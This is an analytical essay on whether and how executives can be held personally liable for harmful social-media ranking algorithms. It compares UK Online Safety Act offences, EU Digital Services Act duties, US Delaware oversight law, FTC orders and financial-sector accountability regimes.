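The named individual may also have little influence over the feed. A company can name its head of compliance, while the head of product decides what the algorithm should increase and answers to the board only for growth. If something goes wrong, the head of compliance could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for decisions someone else made. The arrangement also assumes that the board is willing to ask hard questions, but at Meta the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also chairs the board.

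The code barely covers ranking. Its only measure on recommender systems concerns the safety data that companies collect when they test changes (Ofcom, *Draft consolidated version of u2u code*). In November 2026 Ofcom decided to go further and recommend that certain services remove illegal content from children's recommended feeds (*Statement: Online Safety - Additional Safety Measures*, 2026). Ian Murray, the minister for online safety, put the necessary changes before Parliament the same day (*Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, 2026). The changes still need to complete the parliamentary process, and they will not affect a feed that harms adults with lawful posts.

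### Obstructing the regulator

Ofcom can demand information from a platform through an "information notice". It can also require the company's reply to name a senior manager who is in a position to make sure the company complies with the notice. The *Online Safety Act 2023* defines a senior manager as someone with a significant role in deciding how the company organises its compliance with the Act, or in running that work.

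Under section 110 of the Act, in force since January 2024, the named manager commits an offence if the company breaks certain rules on information and the manager failed to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent it. Breaches include ignoring the notice, giving false answers, handing over encrypted material that Ofcom can't read, and destroying documents.

A manager's liability depends on what they did beforehand. Suppose Ofcom asks for the results of an experiment on teenagers' feeds, and an analyst deletes them. The manager would have a good defence if they had told the team in writing to keep the files, restricted who could delete them and checked that the team had complied, but not if they had forwarded the notice to a colleague and forgotten about it. The Act also protects people who did not know that the company had named them and, in some cases, those who had only just taken the job.

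This is the most direct way British law makes managers personally responsible for information about ranking. Ofcom can ask what an algorithm optimises for and what the company's own tests found. An executive may commit an offence by letting the company lie about a harmful objective, but not by choosing that objective.

However, the offence applies only to someone the company has named in its reply, so nobody can be charged with it if the company never replies. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring a request for information. Prosecutors could still pursue an officer of such a company under the Act's general rule on officers, but they would have to show that the officer agreed to the company's offence, knowingly allowed it or was neglectful.

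The other gap is that under section 199, once Ofcom has fined a company for one of these failures, nobody can prosecute the named manager for failing to prevent it. If the company simply did not comply with the notice, prosecutors must also wait until Ofcom has issued a formal decision and the company has missed the deadline in it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so it will probably choose a fine over a slow criminal case against one person.

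### Disobeying an order

Some British politicians wanted the law to go much further. In 2019 a government white paper raised the idea of making senior managers liable for breaching a duty of care to users, but the bill that followed mostly left it out, as City AM's *Tech bosses behind bars?* recounts. Child safety campaigners argued that companies would respond to the threat of prison but not to fines. Rebel members of Parliament then demanded up to two years in prison for executives whose consent, connivance or neglect led to even a minor breach of the safety duties. They pointed to laws on workplace safety and finance, which they said had improved managers' behaviour.

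The government accepted a narrower version. RPC's *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* explains that officers can be liable when their company fails to comply with a "confirmation decision", Ofcom's formal finding that the company has broken its duties. The decision can order the company to take particular steps. Before issuing one, Ofcom must send a provisional notice, to which the company can respond.

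Under section 138, a person who receives a confirmation decision commits an offence if they fail, without a reasonable excuse, to take certain steps it requires. The steps must relate to specified duties to protect children, or to child sexual exploitation and abuse. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

The recipient will normally be the company, which cannot go to prison. Section 202 extends the offence to any officer who consented to it, connived at it (knew about it and let it happen), or caused it through neglect. Neglect matters most for executives who say they did not know, because a court can convict them if they should have found out. This is close to FitzPatrick's view of culpable ignorance.

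The earlier example of a chief product officer who never opened a memo shows how late the offence applies. Suppose the feed was sending teenagers videos that encouraged eating disorders, which the Act requires platforms to keep from children. Ofcom investigates, confirms that the company broke its duty and orders it to change the feed within three months. The officer may be guilty of neglect if they ignore the order. But they committed no offence under section 138 during the year the memo went unopened, when most of the harm happened.

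An order like this could require changes to ranking, because the duties to protect children extend to the design of algorithms. This makes it the closest British law comes to punishing an executive over a feed. However, the order would have to concern content that the Act treats as harmful to children, so it could not cover an objective that only keeps adults scrolling.

City AM calls the chance of a technology executive going to prison "vanishingly slim", which seems right, since almost any executive who faced a clear order and a possible prison sentence would comply. The threat should still make orders hard to ignore, even if nobody is jailed. But it gives executives little reason to be careful before Ofcom gets involved, when they decide what the algorithm should increase and whether to launch it.

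### The Crime and Policing Act 2026

In April 2026 Parliament extended the same method to intimate images shared without the consent of the person shown. An executive does not automatically commit a crime when the company is late in removing an image, although Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) could give that impression by describing the change as "personal criminal liability for those who fail to comply".

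Section 100 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires platforms to have systems designed to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid report, along with any copies they identify. Missing that deadline is not itself a crime. Ofcom must first issue a confirmation decision and designate one of its steps as an "intimate image content requirement". The "person to whom a confirmation decision is given" then commits an offence by failing to take that step without a reasonable excuse.

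That person will again usually be the company, and executives are liable only under the rule on consent, connivance and neglect. The offence, in force since 29 June 2026, concerns stopping the spread of these images and does not make anyone liable for how a feed ranks other posts.

The same Act has different rules for illegal material about knives and other weapons. The police and other authorised officers can send a platform a notice to remove such content, and the platform must appoint a "content manager", according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*. The Act also makes senior managers personally liable if their platforms fail to act on this content, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. The penalties are civil, so they do not include prison.

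The Act also bans making or supplying "nudification" tools, which generate fake intimate images of real people. This offence, also in force since 29 June, carries up to three years in prison, and a director is guilty too if the company committed it with the director's consent or connivance. A director who negligently failed to notice what the company's image generator was for would not be guilty, although the same degree of neglect about an Ofcom order would be enough for liability. The difference may reflect the seriousness of the offence.

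Under section 250, a company can now be guilty of any criminal offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority (Kingsley Napley, 2026). This makes it easier to convict the company when a manager is guilty, but it does not make managers liable for what their company did.

### The EU's management bodies

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers ranking much more directly. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including TikTok, Instagram, YouTube, LinkedIn and X.

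Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the serious risks that arise from their design and algorithms at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must cover illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public security, and harm to minors or to users' physical and mental well-being. Platforms must specifically consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks.

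Under Article 35 of the DSA, very large online platforms and search engines must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they have found. The article lists testing and adapting their recommender systems as one example. A platform can therefore break the DSA because of how its feed works, even if the feed shows no illegal posts, which is a major difference from Ofcom's code on illegal content.

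Article 41 requires each platform to have a compliance department that is independent of its operations. An independent senior manager must lead the department and report directly to the management body, and the company can't remove this manager without that body's approval. The manager also has a right to warn the management body about risks, so a chief executive cannot lawfully demand to be told first.

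At least once a year, the management body must approve the platform's strategy for managing these risks. It must also give the subject enough time and resources and take an active part in decisions about it. These duties would make it hard for directors to claim after a serious failure that only the engineers were responsible for the algorithm.

However, the DSA has no penalty for directors who neglect these duties. The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, the maximum would be about $12 billion, based on its 2025 revenue. But the Commission can't fine or dismiss a director. It can question the company, and any action against the directors is then up to the shareholders.

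It is also unclear how much power the relevant directors have. Meta and TikTok provide their services in the EU through Irish subsidiaries. If the management body in Article 41 is the subsidiary's board, the directors who approve the risk strategy may have no more authority over the ranking objective than a moderator does, because senior people at the parent company are likely to set it.

### TikTok, Meta and viewing time

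The Commission began to use these articles against the design of feeds in 2026. On 6 February it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. In its view, TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users, especially minors, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as the time minors spent on the app at night. TikTok called this description of its platform false and said it would challenge the findings.

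The Commission then issued preliminary findings against Meta in July and further ones against TikTok in November. It demands, among other things, that TikTok's recommender system stop relying on viewing time.

The Commission's demand is unusual because it concerns the algorithm's goal. Most regulators have asked platforms to remove posts, add warnings or give users more settings, but not to change what their algorithms optimise for. The New Mexico judge declined to order changes to Meta's algorithms, partly on constitutional grounds. The Commission faces fewer legal obstacles and has, in effect, told a company that it is optimising for the wrong thing.

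The objective that TikTok adopts instead might be similar. The chance that a user finishes a video, or watches it twice, is closely related to viewing time, as Instagram's "sessions" were. To have much effect, the Commission would probably have to examine how the new objective affects users' behaviour, not only whether the formula still mentions viewing time.

The European Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta do not name any executives. Each company can examine the evidence, respond and offer changes before the Commission makes a final decision, and can challenge that decision in court. If the Commission confirms its findings, the companies could face large fines, but the people who chose to optimize for viewing time would owe nothing under the Digital Services Act.

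A German court ruled in September 2026 on how Meta ranks advertisements, but that case, too, concerned the company's conduct, not its managers' personal liability.

### Proposals to make executives liable

On 26 November 2025 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on protecting minors online by 483 votes to 92, with 86 abstentions. Parliament suggested making senior managers personally liable for serious and persistent breaches, particularly of the rules on minors and age checks, and called for a ban on engagement-based recommender systems for minors. The resolution is not binding, since only the Commission can propose EU legislation.

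Limiting liability to "serious and persistent" breaches would avoid punishing an executive for one bad launch. It would also cover earlier conduct than the British offence does, because a company could persist in a breach for years before anyone ordered it to stop. Much would depend on how a law defined "serious" and "persistent", since the resolution does not define them.

Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, proposed more severe rules in a speech in Dubai in February 2026. He said his government would make platform executives legally responsible for violations on their sites, and criminally liable if they failed to remove illegal or hateful content. He also promised to make it a crime to manipulate algorithms to amplify illegal content. Neither measure appears to have become law by early December 2026, and Sánchez leads a minority government that often struggles to pass legislation.

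The amplification offence is the only one of these measures that would punish a ranking decision directly, but it would be hard to apply. An algorithm that increases engagement will sometimes promote an illegal post unintentionally. Prosecutors would almost never succeed if they had to prove that an executive meant to promote illegal material, but every large platform would routinely be guilty if they only had to prove that the algorithm promoted it. A workable offence would need a standard between these two, such as keeping a ranking objective after learning that it regularly spreads illegal posts. Spain would also have to show that its law is compatible with the DSA, which is meant to replace separate national rules on the same subject.

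### Over-removal and hostages

A common objection to personal criminal liability is that executives would protect themselves by removing too much. A manager could go to prison over an illegal post that stays up, while removing a lawful one costs the company almost nothing. Fines create less of this pressure because a company can treat occasional ones as a business expense. Pavel Durov, the chief executive of Telegram, who has an obvious interest in the matter, made this argument in a message to the app's users in Spain after Sánchez's speech.

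The closest large test is Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG), which required large platforms to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and allowed fines of up to €50 million. According to the platforms' own reports for the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27% of the items reported under the law, Facebook 21% and Twitter 11%, so they were not deleting everything that drew a complaint. But the figures do not show how many of the deleted posts were lawful, and they leave out posts that the companies removed under their own rules.

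In 2024 The Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, had lawyers examine comments that had disappeared from Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the comments were legal, depending on the country and platform, with the highest share in Germany. This is consistent with over-removal. However, platforms and page owners also delete lawful comments because they are spam or insults, and the share was also very high in Sweden, which had no comparable law.

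Both pieces of evidence concern fines on companies, so they may understate the effect of threatening prison. The evidence on threats to individual employees is more worrying. In September 2021, Apple and Google removed an app made by allies of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny on the first day of a parliamentary election. The New York Times reported that the authorities had threatened to prosecute particular Google employees in Russia. Those employees had no power over the app store's policy and were targeted because the police could reach them.

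Democracies can put similar pressure on staff. In August 2024 X closed its office in Brazil, saying that a Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, had threatened to arrest its legal representative there. Moraes then suspended X in Brazil because it had no representative in the country, and the network returned in October after complying with his orders. Many people thought X was in the wrong, but its representative faced arrest rather than Elon Musk, who had decided to defy the court.

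The British offences avoid part of the over-removal problem. Managers do not have to guess whether each post is illegal, because they can be liable only if the company disobeys an order that sets out what it must do. The 48-hour rule for intimate images does less to prevent over-removal. A platform can leave an image up if it considers the report mistaken, but a cautious company will remove it, so some lawful images will disappear. That seems justified to protect people whose intimate pictures are spreading without their consent, though it would be much harder to justify for political speech.

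Rules about an algorithm's objectives raise the problem least. TikTok could stop ranking videos by viewing time without removing any of them. Under Spain's proposed offence, however, someone would have to decide which posts are illegal before the algorithm could avoid promoting them. A nervous executive might push every doubtful post far down the feed, and its author might never find out, whereas authors can at least see when their posts have been removed.

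British law can in principle be enforced against executives wherever they live, and its rule on officers applies to companies formed abroad. But extraditing an American executive over an Ofcom order would be slow and might well fail. The managers British police can easily reach run local sales, policy and compliance teams, and few of them can change a ranking objective. A law that makes "senior managers" liable regardless of what they control could therefore punish people for algorithms they can't change.

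| Measure | Who is bound | What they must do | Penalty | Is ranking covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's governance measures | The platform, which names an accountable individual | Explain decisions to the board, record managers' responsibilities, check that safety measures work | None for the individual; the company risks a fine if it breaks the underlying duties | Only where it affects illegal content |
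| UK information offences | The senior manager named to Ofcom | Take all reasonable steps to prevent false, missing or destroyed information | Prosecution | No, but information about ranking is |
| UK offence of disobeying an order on child safety | The company, and officers who consent, connive or are neglectful | Carry out the steps Ofcom has ordered | Fine or up to two years in prison | Yes, if the order requires a change to it |
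| UK offence on intimate images (in force since June 2026) | The company, and officers who consent, connive or are neglectful | Carry out the steps Ofcom has ordered | Fine or up to two years in prison | No |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Very large platforms | Assess and reduce serious risks | Company fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Yes |
| DSA, Article 41 | The platform's management body and head of compliance | Approve the risk strategy, provide resources, oversee compliance | Company fine only | Yes, as part of the risk strategy |
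| European Parliament's resolution | Senior managers, if the EU legislates | Avoid serious and persistent breaches | None; not binding | Unclear |
| Spain's plan | Executives, if it becomes law | Remove illegal content and not amplify it | Criminal liability | Yes, for illegal content |

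## When are directors and officers liable under general law?

Under general American law, directors and officers are personally liable mainly when they act in bad faith towards their own company or take part in a wrong themselves. Regulators can also issue orders that bind an executive by name, and a few criminal laws punish managers who knew nothing of the offence. No American court appears to have held an executive personally liable for how a feed ranks posts.

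### The duty of oversight

Delaware is the legal home of more than 60% of the Fortune 500, according to Insurance Journal (2025), so its courts largely decide what American directors owe their companies. In 1996 the state's Court of Chancery reviewed a settlement with the directors of Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over claims that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. The court wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring whether the company is obeying the law.

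A director can breach this duty of oversight by making no real effort to set up such a system, or by having one and deliberately ignoring its warnings. In both cases shareholders must prove bad faith. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) explains that the directors must have known they were not doing their job, so a failure of the system is not enough. This requirement matters because Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, as most large companies do, but not for bad faith.

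In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a bank had paid $50 million in penalties after its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. According to Mayer Brown (2019), the directors were not liable because they had received no warning.

The Delaware Supreme Court was less forgiving in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, which made only ice cream, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers already had test results showing the bacteria in some of its plants, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them, according to Skadden (2019). The court held that leaving managers to decide whether to mention food safety to the board did not count as a reporting system for a risk so central to the business (JD Supra). It allowed the shareholders' claim to go ahead, and the case later settled for $60 million.

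A case closer to algorithms involved Boeing, whose faulty flight-control software contributed to two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let shareholders pursue claims against the directors, who allegedly had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular reports on it. Insurers paid $237.5 million to settle. The shareholders only had to argue that the directors should have had a way to hear about the software's dangers, not that they should have understood the software.

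*In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) confirmed that officers, the managers who run a company from day to day, also have a duty of oversight. Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, McDonald's global head of human resources, for ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and for harassing employees himself. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the claim. Officers must gather information about their own area, deal with problems there and report serious ones to their superiors. Their duty is narrower outside that area, but they can't ignore credible evidence that the company is breaking the law. Like directors, they are liable for breaching this duty only if they act in bad faith.

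Fairhurst never faced a trial, because Laster dismissed the claim that March on other grounds, as Duane Morris' *Demand Futility Saves McDonald's Former Executive from Potential Caremark Liability* (2023) explains. In a "derivative" suit like this one, shareholders bring a claim that belongs to the company. They must first ask the board to sue, unless they can show that at least half of its members could not consider the request impartially. Laster had already found that the claims against the McDonald's directors failed, so the directors had no liability of their own to fear and the decision whether to sue Fairhurst was theirs. Shareholders can therefore have a good case against an officer and still lose it because the board has done nothing wrong.

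### A board that never hears about its ranking algorithm

Suppose the board of a video app has never received a report on its ranking algorithm. The minutes cover revenue, user numbers and lawsuits, but not what the feed is designed to increase or how it affects teenagers.

Shareholders would compare the board to Blue Bell's, since the feed is as central to this company as ice cream was to Blue Bell. In *Board Oversight of Privacy and Cybersecurity Risk*, the lawyers Haas, Sotto and colleagues read the Blue Bell decision as having implications for privacy and cybersecurity, and ranking seems at least as important to a video app as either.

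The comparison is weakened by the fact that food-safety law applied to Blue Bell's ice cream, while American law has no similar code for recommendation feeds. Delaware courts treat lawful risks as a matter of business judgment. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors over losses on subprime mortgages, because shareholders elect directors to weigh such risks. Courts may likewise dismiss claims against a board that never asked whether its company's feed made teenagers unhappy.

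A board that never asked whether the feed was lawful would be at greater risk of liability. A claim against such a board has become easier to make since platforms acquired legal duties that affect ranking, including those under the EU's Digital Services Act and Meta's 2026 settlement with the states. Directors who knowingly let a company break the law cannot defend themselves by showing that the violation was profitable.

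Even then, a poor reporting system can protect directors. Hackers breached the software company SolarWinds in 2020, and the board committees responsible for cybersecurity had allegedly not reported to the full board on the subject for about two years. The Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' claim in 2022 because weak reporting by a functioning committee did not amount to bad faith. One slide a year about the feed might therefore be enough to protect the video app's directors, even though they would learn very little from it.

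An officer's liability would depend on how the officer responded to warnings. In the earlier example, a chief product officer never opened a memo about dieting videos. The warning never reached the directors, so they would probably not be liable. The officer might not be liable either. Shareholders would have to show that the officer knew of evidence of wrongdoing and consciously did nothing, and leaving a memo unread is only careless unless the officer avoided it on purpose. Delaware law is much more lenient here than the moral standard, under which the officer was plainly to blame.

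The teenagers who watched the dieting videos would gain nothing directly from such a suit, because any damages go to the company. Directors owe this duty to their company and its shareholders, not to its users. In another case against Zuckerberg and Meta's directors, the plaintiff argued that they should consider the damage Meta did to the wider economy, where most of its shareholders also had investments. Laster ruled that they owed duties to investors only as owners of Meta (*Legal Newsline's Mark Zuckerberg has no duty to fix the world, judge rules*).

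### The Meta shareholders' case

The first lawsuit of this kind to reach trial was against Zuckerberg and other current and former leaders of Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). It concerned privacy. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. In 2019 Facebook paid the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, a $5 billion fine for violating a 2012 privacy order.

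The shareholders alleged that the directors had failed to make Facebook obey the 2012 order. Unlike the plaintiffs in many such cases, they could point to a specific legal duty that the company had already paid a large fine for breaching. They also alleged that the board had overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. One trial witness said the directors considered Zuckerberg essential to the business and had seen no indication that he was personally involved in the privacy failures (Bloomberg's *Meta Investors Settle Suit With Zuckerberg, Other Officials*).

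The trial opened on 16 July 2025, and the parties settled the next day, before Zuckerberg could testify. They disclosed the terms that November:

- Insurers would pay Meta $190 million. The shareholders had sought about $8 billion, according to KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*.
- Meta would strengthen its privacy monitoring and its protection of employees who report privacy problems.
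- The directors would get a code of conduct on conflicts of interest and legal compliance, and the company would change its policy on insider trading.
- Nobody admitted wrongdoing.

The Court of Chancery approved the settlement in April 2026. The shareholders' lawyers had planned to ask for up to 30% of the money and $4.8 million in expenses. If they received all of that, about $128 million was left for Meta.

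Scott+Scott, one of the law firms that brought the case, calls the $190 million settlement "a clear message" to powerful directors (*$190M Settlement Secured in Case Against Meta*). The message is weaker than the sum suggests because insurers paid the settlement, not the defendants. Such insurance policies usually exclude dishonesty that a court has finally established, so directors have a strong reason to settle before judgment. Still, the case took seven years, and the shareholders' lawyers questioned 27 witnesses under oath, including Zuckerberg (PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for $190 million over privacy failures*). An executive may want to avoid such a case even if an insurer pays.

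### Taking part in the wrong

Injured users can sue an executive directly under tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence and fraud. An executive is liable for taking part in the wrong, ordering it or cooperating in it, but not just for running a company that caused harm.

In 25 of the lawsuits over social media addiction, young users and their families sued Zuckerberg personally as well as Meta. They accused him of fraudulently and negligently concealing the dangers of Facebook and Instagram. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases in Oakland, dismissed these claims in two stages.

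The first ruling was the Northern District of California's *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction/Personal Injury Products Liability Litigation* (April 2024). The plaintiffs had confirmed that they were suing Zuckerberg over what he left out, not over any false statement. People are usually free to stay silent unless they have a duty to disclose, which often comes from a relationship such as that between buyer and seller. Zuckerberg had no such relationship with the plaintiffs, and being Meta's public face did not create one. The judge let the plaintiffs try again by arguing that he had taken part in Meta's own concealment.

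They did, and in November 2024 Rogers dismissed that claim too. The plaintiffs alleged that Zuckerberg controlled the design of the products, knew about the risks, turned down safety proposals such as a ban on plastic-surgery filters, and told the public that the platforms were safe. Rogers replied that "control of corporate activity alone is insufficient" (Courthouse News' *Zuckerberg scores win in sprawling case over addictive nature of Facebook, Instagram*). Otherwise, a chief executive would be liable for everything the company did. Turning down a safety proposal was not the same as ordering anyone to hide information. The plaintiffs had not alleged, for example, that he told an employee to suppress a forthcoming report (Products Liability Law Reporter's *Court dismisses several direct claims against Mark Zuckerberg* (2025)).

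Rogers ruled only on whether Zuckerberg had taken part in *concealment*, because that was the wrong the plaintiffs alleged against him. Setting a target for time spent is poor evidence of concealment but could be good evidence of taking part in negligent design, which was the basis of the later Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube. A plaintiff would still have to show that the executive personally owed users a duty of care, and states differ on when an officer does. Rogers also ruled before the plaintiffs had gathered all their evidence, and accepted that further evidence might show "a more active participation".

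A court can make Zuckerberg explain his decisions even when he is not a defendant. In July 2026 a Los Angeles judge ordered him to testify at a second trial (Law360's *Meta's Zuckerberg Ordered Back For 2nd LA Social Media Trial*). This is a form of accountability without personal liability, but it lasts only while somebody is suing the company.

Nobody can be liable for taking part in something the law protects. Section 230 shields platforms from liability for users' posts, but it is still unsettled whether it also covers recommending them. One federal appeals court held in 2019 that it does, and another held in 2024 that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and so not covered. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit left the question open in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). It held only that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from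 being sued, so Meta and TikTok could not appeal before trial. Critics such as Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230 stories*, object that ending weak cases early was the law's main benefit. In November New York's highest court also avoided the question when it voted four to three to dismiss lawsuits against Meta, Google and Reddit over the racist murder of ten people in Buffalo (Peltz (2026), in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). The majority reasoned that the gunman's crime was too extraordinary to be a foreseeable result of how the platforms were designed. A footnote limits this reasoning to cases where the allegedly addicted user harmed someone else, so young people who were harmed themselves could still sue (Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*).

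### Orders that name an executive

The FTC can pursue executives more easily than injured users can. According to ZwillGen's *FTC Take Note* (2024), it must show that the person took part in the unlawful practice or "had authority to control" it, and that they knew of the deception, were recklessly indifferent to the truth or deliberately avoided it. ZwillGen, a law firm that defends companies, calls this "very similar" to the test Rogers applied and expects the Zuckerberg ruling to make the FTC's cases harder. That seems doubtful, because Rogers held that control was not enough to show participation, whereas under the FTC's test control can replace participation if the executive also had the necessary knowledge.

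A later case supports the broader reading. The FTC sued Amazon and several of its executives over the design of the pages where customers joined and cancelled Prime. In September 2025 a federal judge in Seattle ruled that two of the executives would be personally liable if the FTC proved its case at trial. Amazon settled days later for $2.5 billion.

The FTC's best-known order affecting an executive came from its 2019 settlement with Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Zuckerberg must certify every quarter that the company has the privacy programme the order requires, and every year that it is complying with the whole order. The company's compliance officers must certify this separately. Anyone who signs a false certification can face civil or criminal penalties. The order also created a privacy committee of independent directors, whom Zuckerberg cannot remove on his own even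 though he controls most of the shareholder votes.

Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it released Facebook's executives, including Zuckerberg, from liability without a full investigation of what they had done. The certifications made Zuckerberg answerable only for future conduct.

It is hard to tell how much the order achieved. Meta says it has spent more than $8 billion on privacy since 2019, but the $5 billion fine might have prompted that spending without any certification. In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully, citing an independent assessor who had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. It proposed banning the company from profiting from the data of users under 18, which Meta called a political stunt. The FTC did not accuse Zuckerberg of certifying anything falsely. An executive who relies on subordinates' reports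 that look reasonable can sign a false statement without lying, so certification is a weak threat unless someone also checks what the executive did before signing.

The FTC's order on Drizly, an alcohol-delivery company that belonged to Uber, was smaller but applied to the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, by name. In 2020 a hacker stole data on about 2.5 million Drizly customers. The FTC alleged that Rellas had known about security problems for two years and had never hired a senior manager to deal with them. The final order, issued in January 2023, requires Rellas to make sure that any other business he moves to has a security programme if it collects data on more than 25,000 people and he is its majority owner, its chief executive or a senior officer responsible for security.

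Uber closed Drizly in 2024, but the order still applies to Rellas, although an executive can normally leave a company's legal problems behind by changing jobs. The order imposed no fine on him, and no public evidence shows that it changed how he or other executives behave. The order might even be an advantage to his next employer. ZwillGen reports that the FTC now routinely asks companies under investigation to identify the individuals responsible for relevant decisions, which could affect more executives than the order does.

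Neither order covers ranking, so Zuckerberg can truthfully certify that Facebook protects its users' data even if its feed uses that data to maximise the time they spend on Facebook.

### Crimes that need no knowledge

The strictest American rule is the "responsible corporate officer" doctrine, under which managers can be guilty of a crime they neither committed nor knew about. It comes from two Supreme Court cases about food and drugs.

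Joseph Dotterweich ran a small company in Buffalo that bought medicines, relabelled them and sold them to doctors. Some of its shipments were mislabelled or weaker than they should have been. The jury convicted him but not the company, and in 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Congress had put the burden on people with a responsible share in distributing the products, because customers could not protect themselves.

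John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and the Food and Drug Administration wrote to Park about it. He consulted his staff, who told him that the manager in charge was dealing with the problem. Two months after the letter, inspectors found rodents there again. Park argued that he had delegated the work to people he trusted, but in 1975 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, for which he had been fined $250. He had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. He could have escaped liability by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

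Park would almost certainly have won under Delaware's duty of oversight, because he had a reporting system and responded to the warning. His case closely resembles that of a chief executive who hears about a harmful feed, asks a vice president to fix it and never checks the result.

The doctrine still applies in only a few fields, mainly food, drugs and medical devices. Some environmental laws also name responsible corporate officers, but they usually require negligence or knowledge. Courts normally presume that a crime requires a guilty mind. They have made exceptions where Congress regulated dangerous products, the people selling them knew that strict rules applied, and the penalties were light. A first offence under the food and drug law carries up to a year in prison, and judges rarely impose it. When two egg producers were each sentenced to three months in prison over a 2010 salmonella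 outbreak, an appeals court upheld the sentences, but one of the judges in the majority stressed that the men had been negligent.

Congress would have to pass a new law to apply the doctrine to feeds, and the law would need to define the offence. Nobody has a test for a harmful feed that is as clear as an inspector's photograph of rodent droppings. The law would also face a constitutional problem, because in *Smith v. California* (1959) the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made booksellers guilty of stocking obscene books even if they did not know what the books contained. The Court reasoned that booksellers would stock only what they had inspected, which would keep lawful books from the public. This gives constitutional weight to the earlier worry that executives would remove too many lawful posts, although no court has tested a law aimed at the algorithm's objective.

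### From the manager to the company

Conversely, section 250 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes a company guilty of its senior managers' crimes.

To convict a company, prosecutors used to have to show that the offender was its "directing mind and will", which was difficult in large organisations where many people share decisions. A 2023 law let them rely on an offence by any "senior manager", but only for economic crimes such as fraud. Section 250 extended this to all offences on 29 June 2026. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in running, or making decisions about, the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities, according to Pinsent Masons' *Corporate criminal attribution for UK senior managers* (2026). The head of a large platform's recommendation team might well qualify without being on the board.

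The company cannot defend itself by showing that it took reasonable steps to prevent the crime. It can still argue that a prosecution would not be in the public interest, and Pinsent Masons suggests that a company with good precautions could urge prosecutors to focus on the individual. Focusing on the individual may be fair if a manager ignored clear rules, but the availability of this argument also gives the company a reason to present a shared failure as one person's crime.

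The rule adds little where a manager chose a harmful objective, because that choice is not a crime, so there is nothing to attribute to the company. It would matter if the manager destroyed the results of an experiment on teenagers' feeds to obstruct an investigation. That could amount to perverting the course of justice, and prosecutors could then charge the company as well as the manager.

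## Has personal accountability changed how managers behave in finance?

Personal accountability rules have made it clearer who is responsible for what in finance, but there is little evidence that they have led managers to make better decisions. Most of the favourable evidence is managers' own opinions. Studies of nineteenth-century bankers and of American company accounts did measure changes in behaviour, although some of the company managers seem to have replaced one way of making the figures look better with another.

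Financial regulators have the longest record of holding named managers accountable for complicated systems. Some of these, such as a bank's lending software, are recommendation algorithms.

### The Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run the regime. The PRA oversees the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the FCA deals mainly with how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

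The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains how a bank assigns responsibilities to individuals. The bank first identifies its senior managers, who include the chief executive, the heads of finance and operations, and the chairs of the board and its main committees. It then divides among them a list of "prescribed responsibilities", such as outsourcing and the treatment of whistleblowers. Each manager has a statement of responsibilities, and a map shows how the statements fit together.

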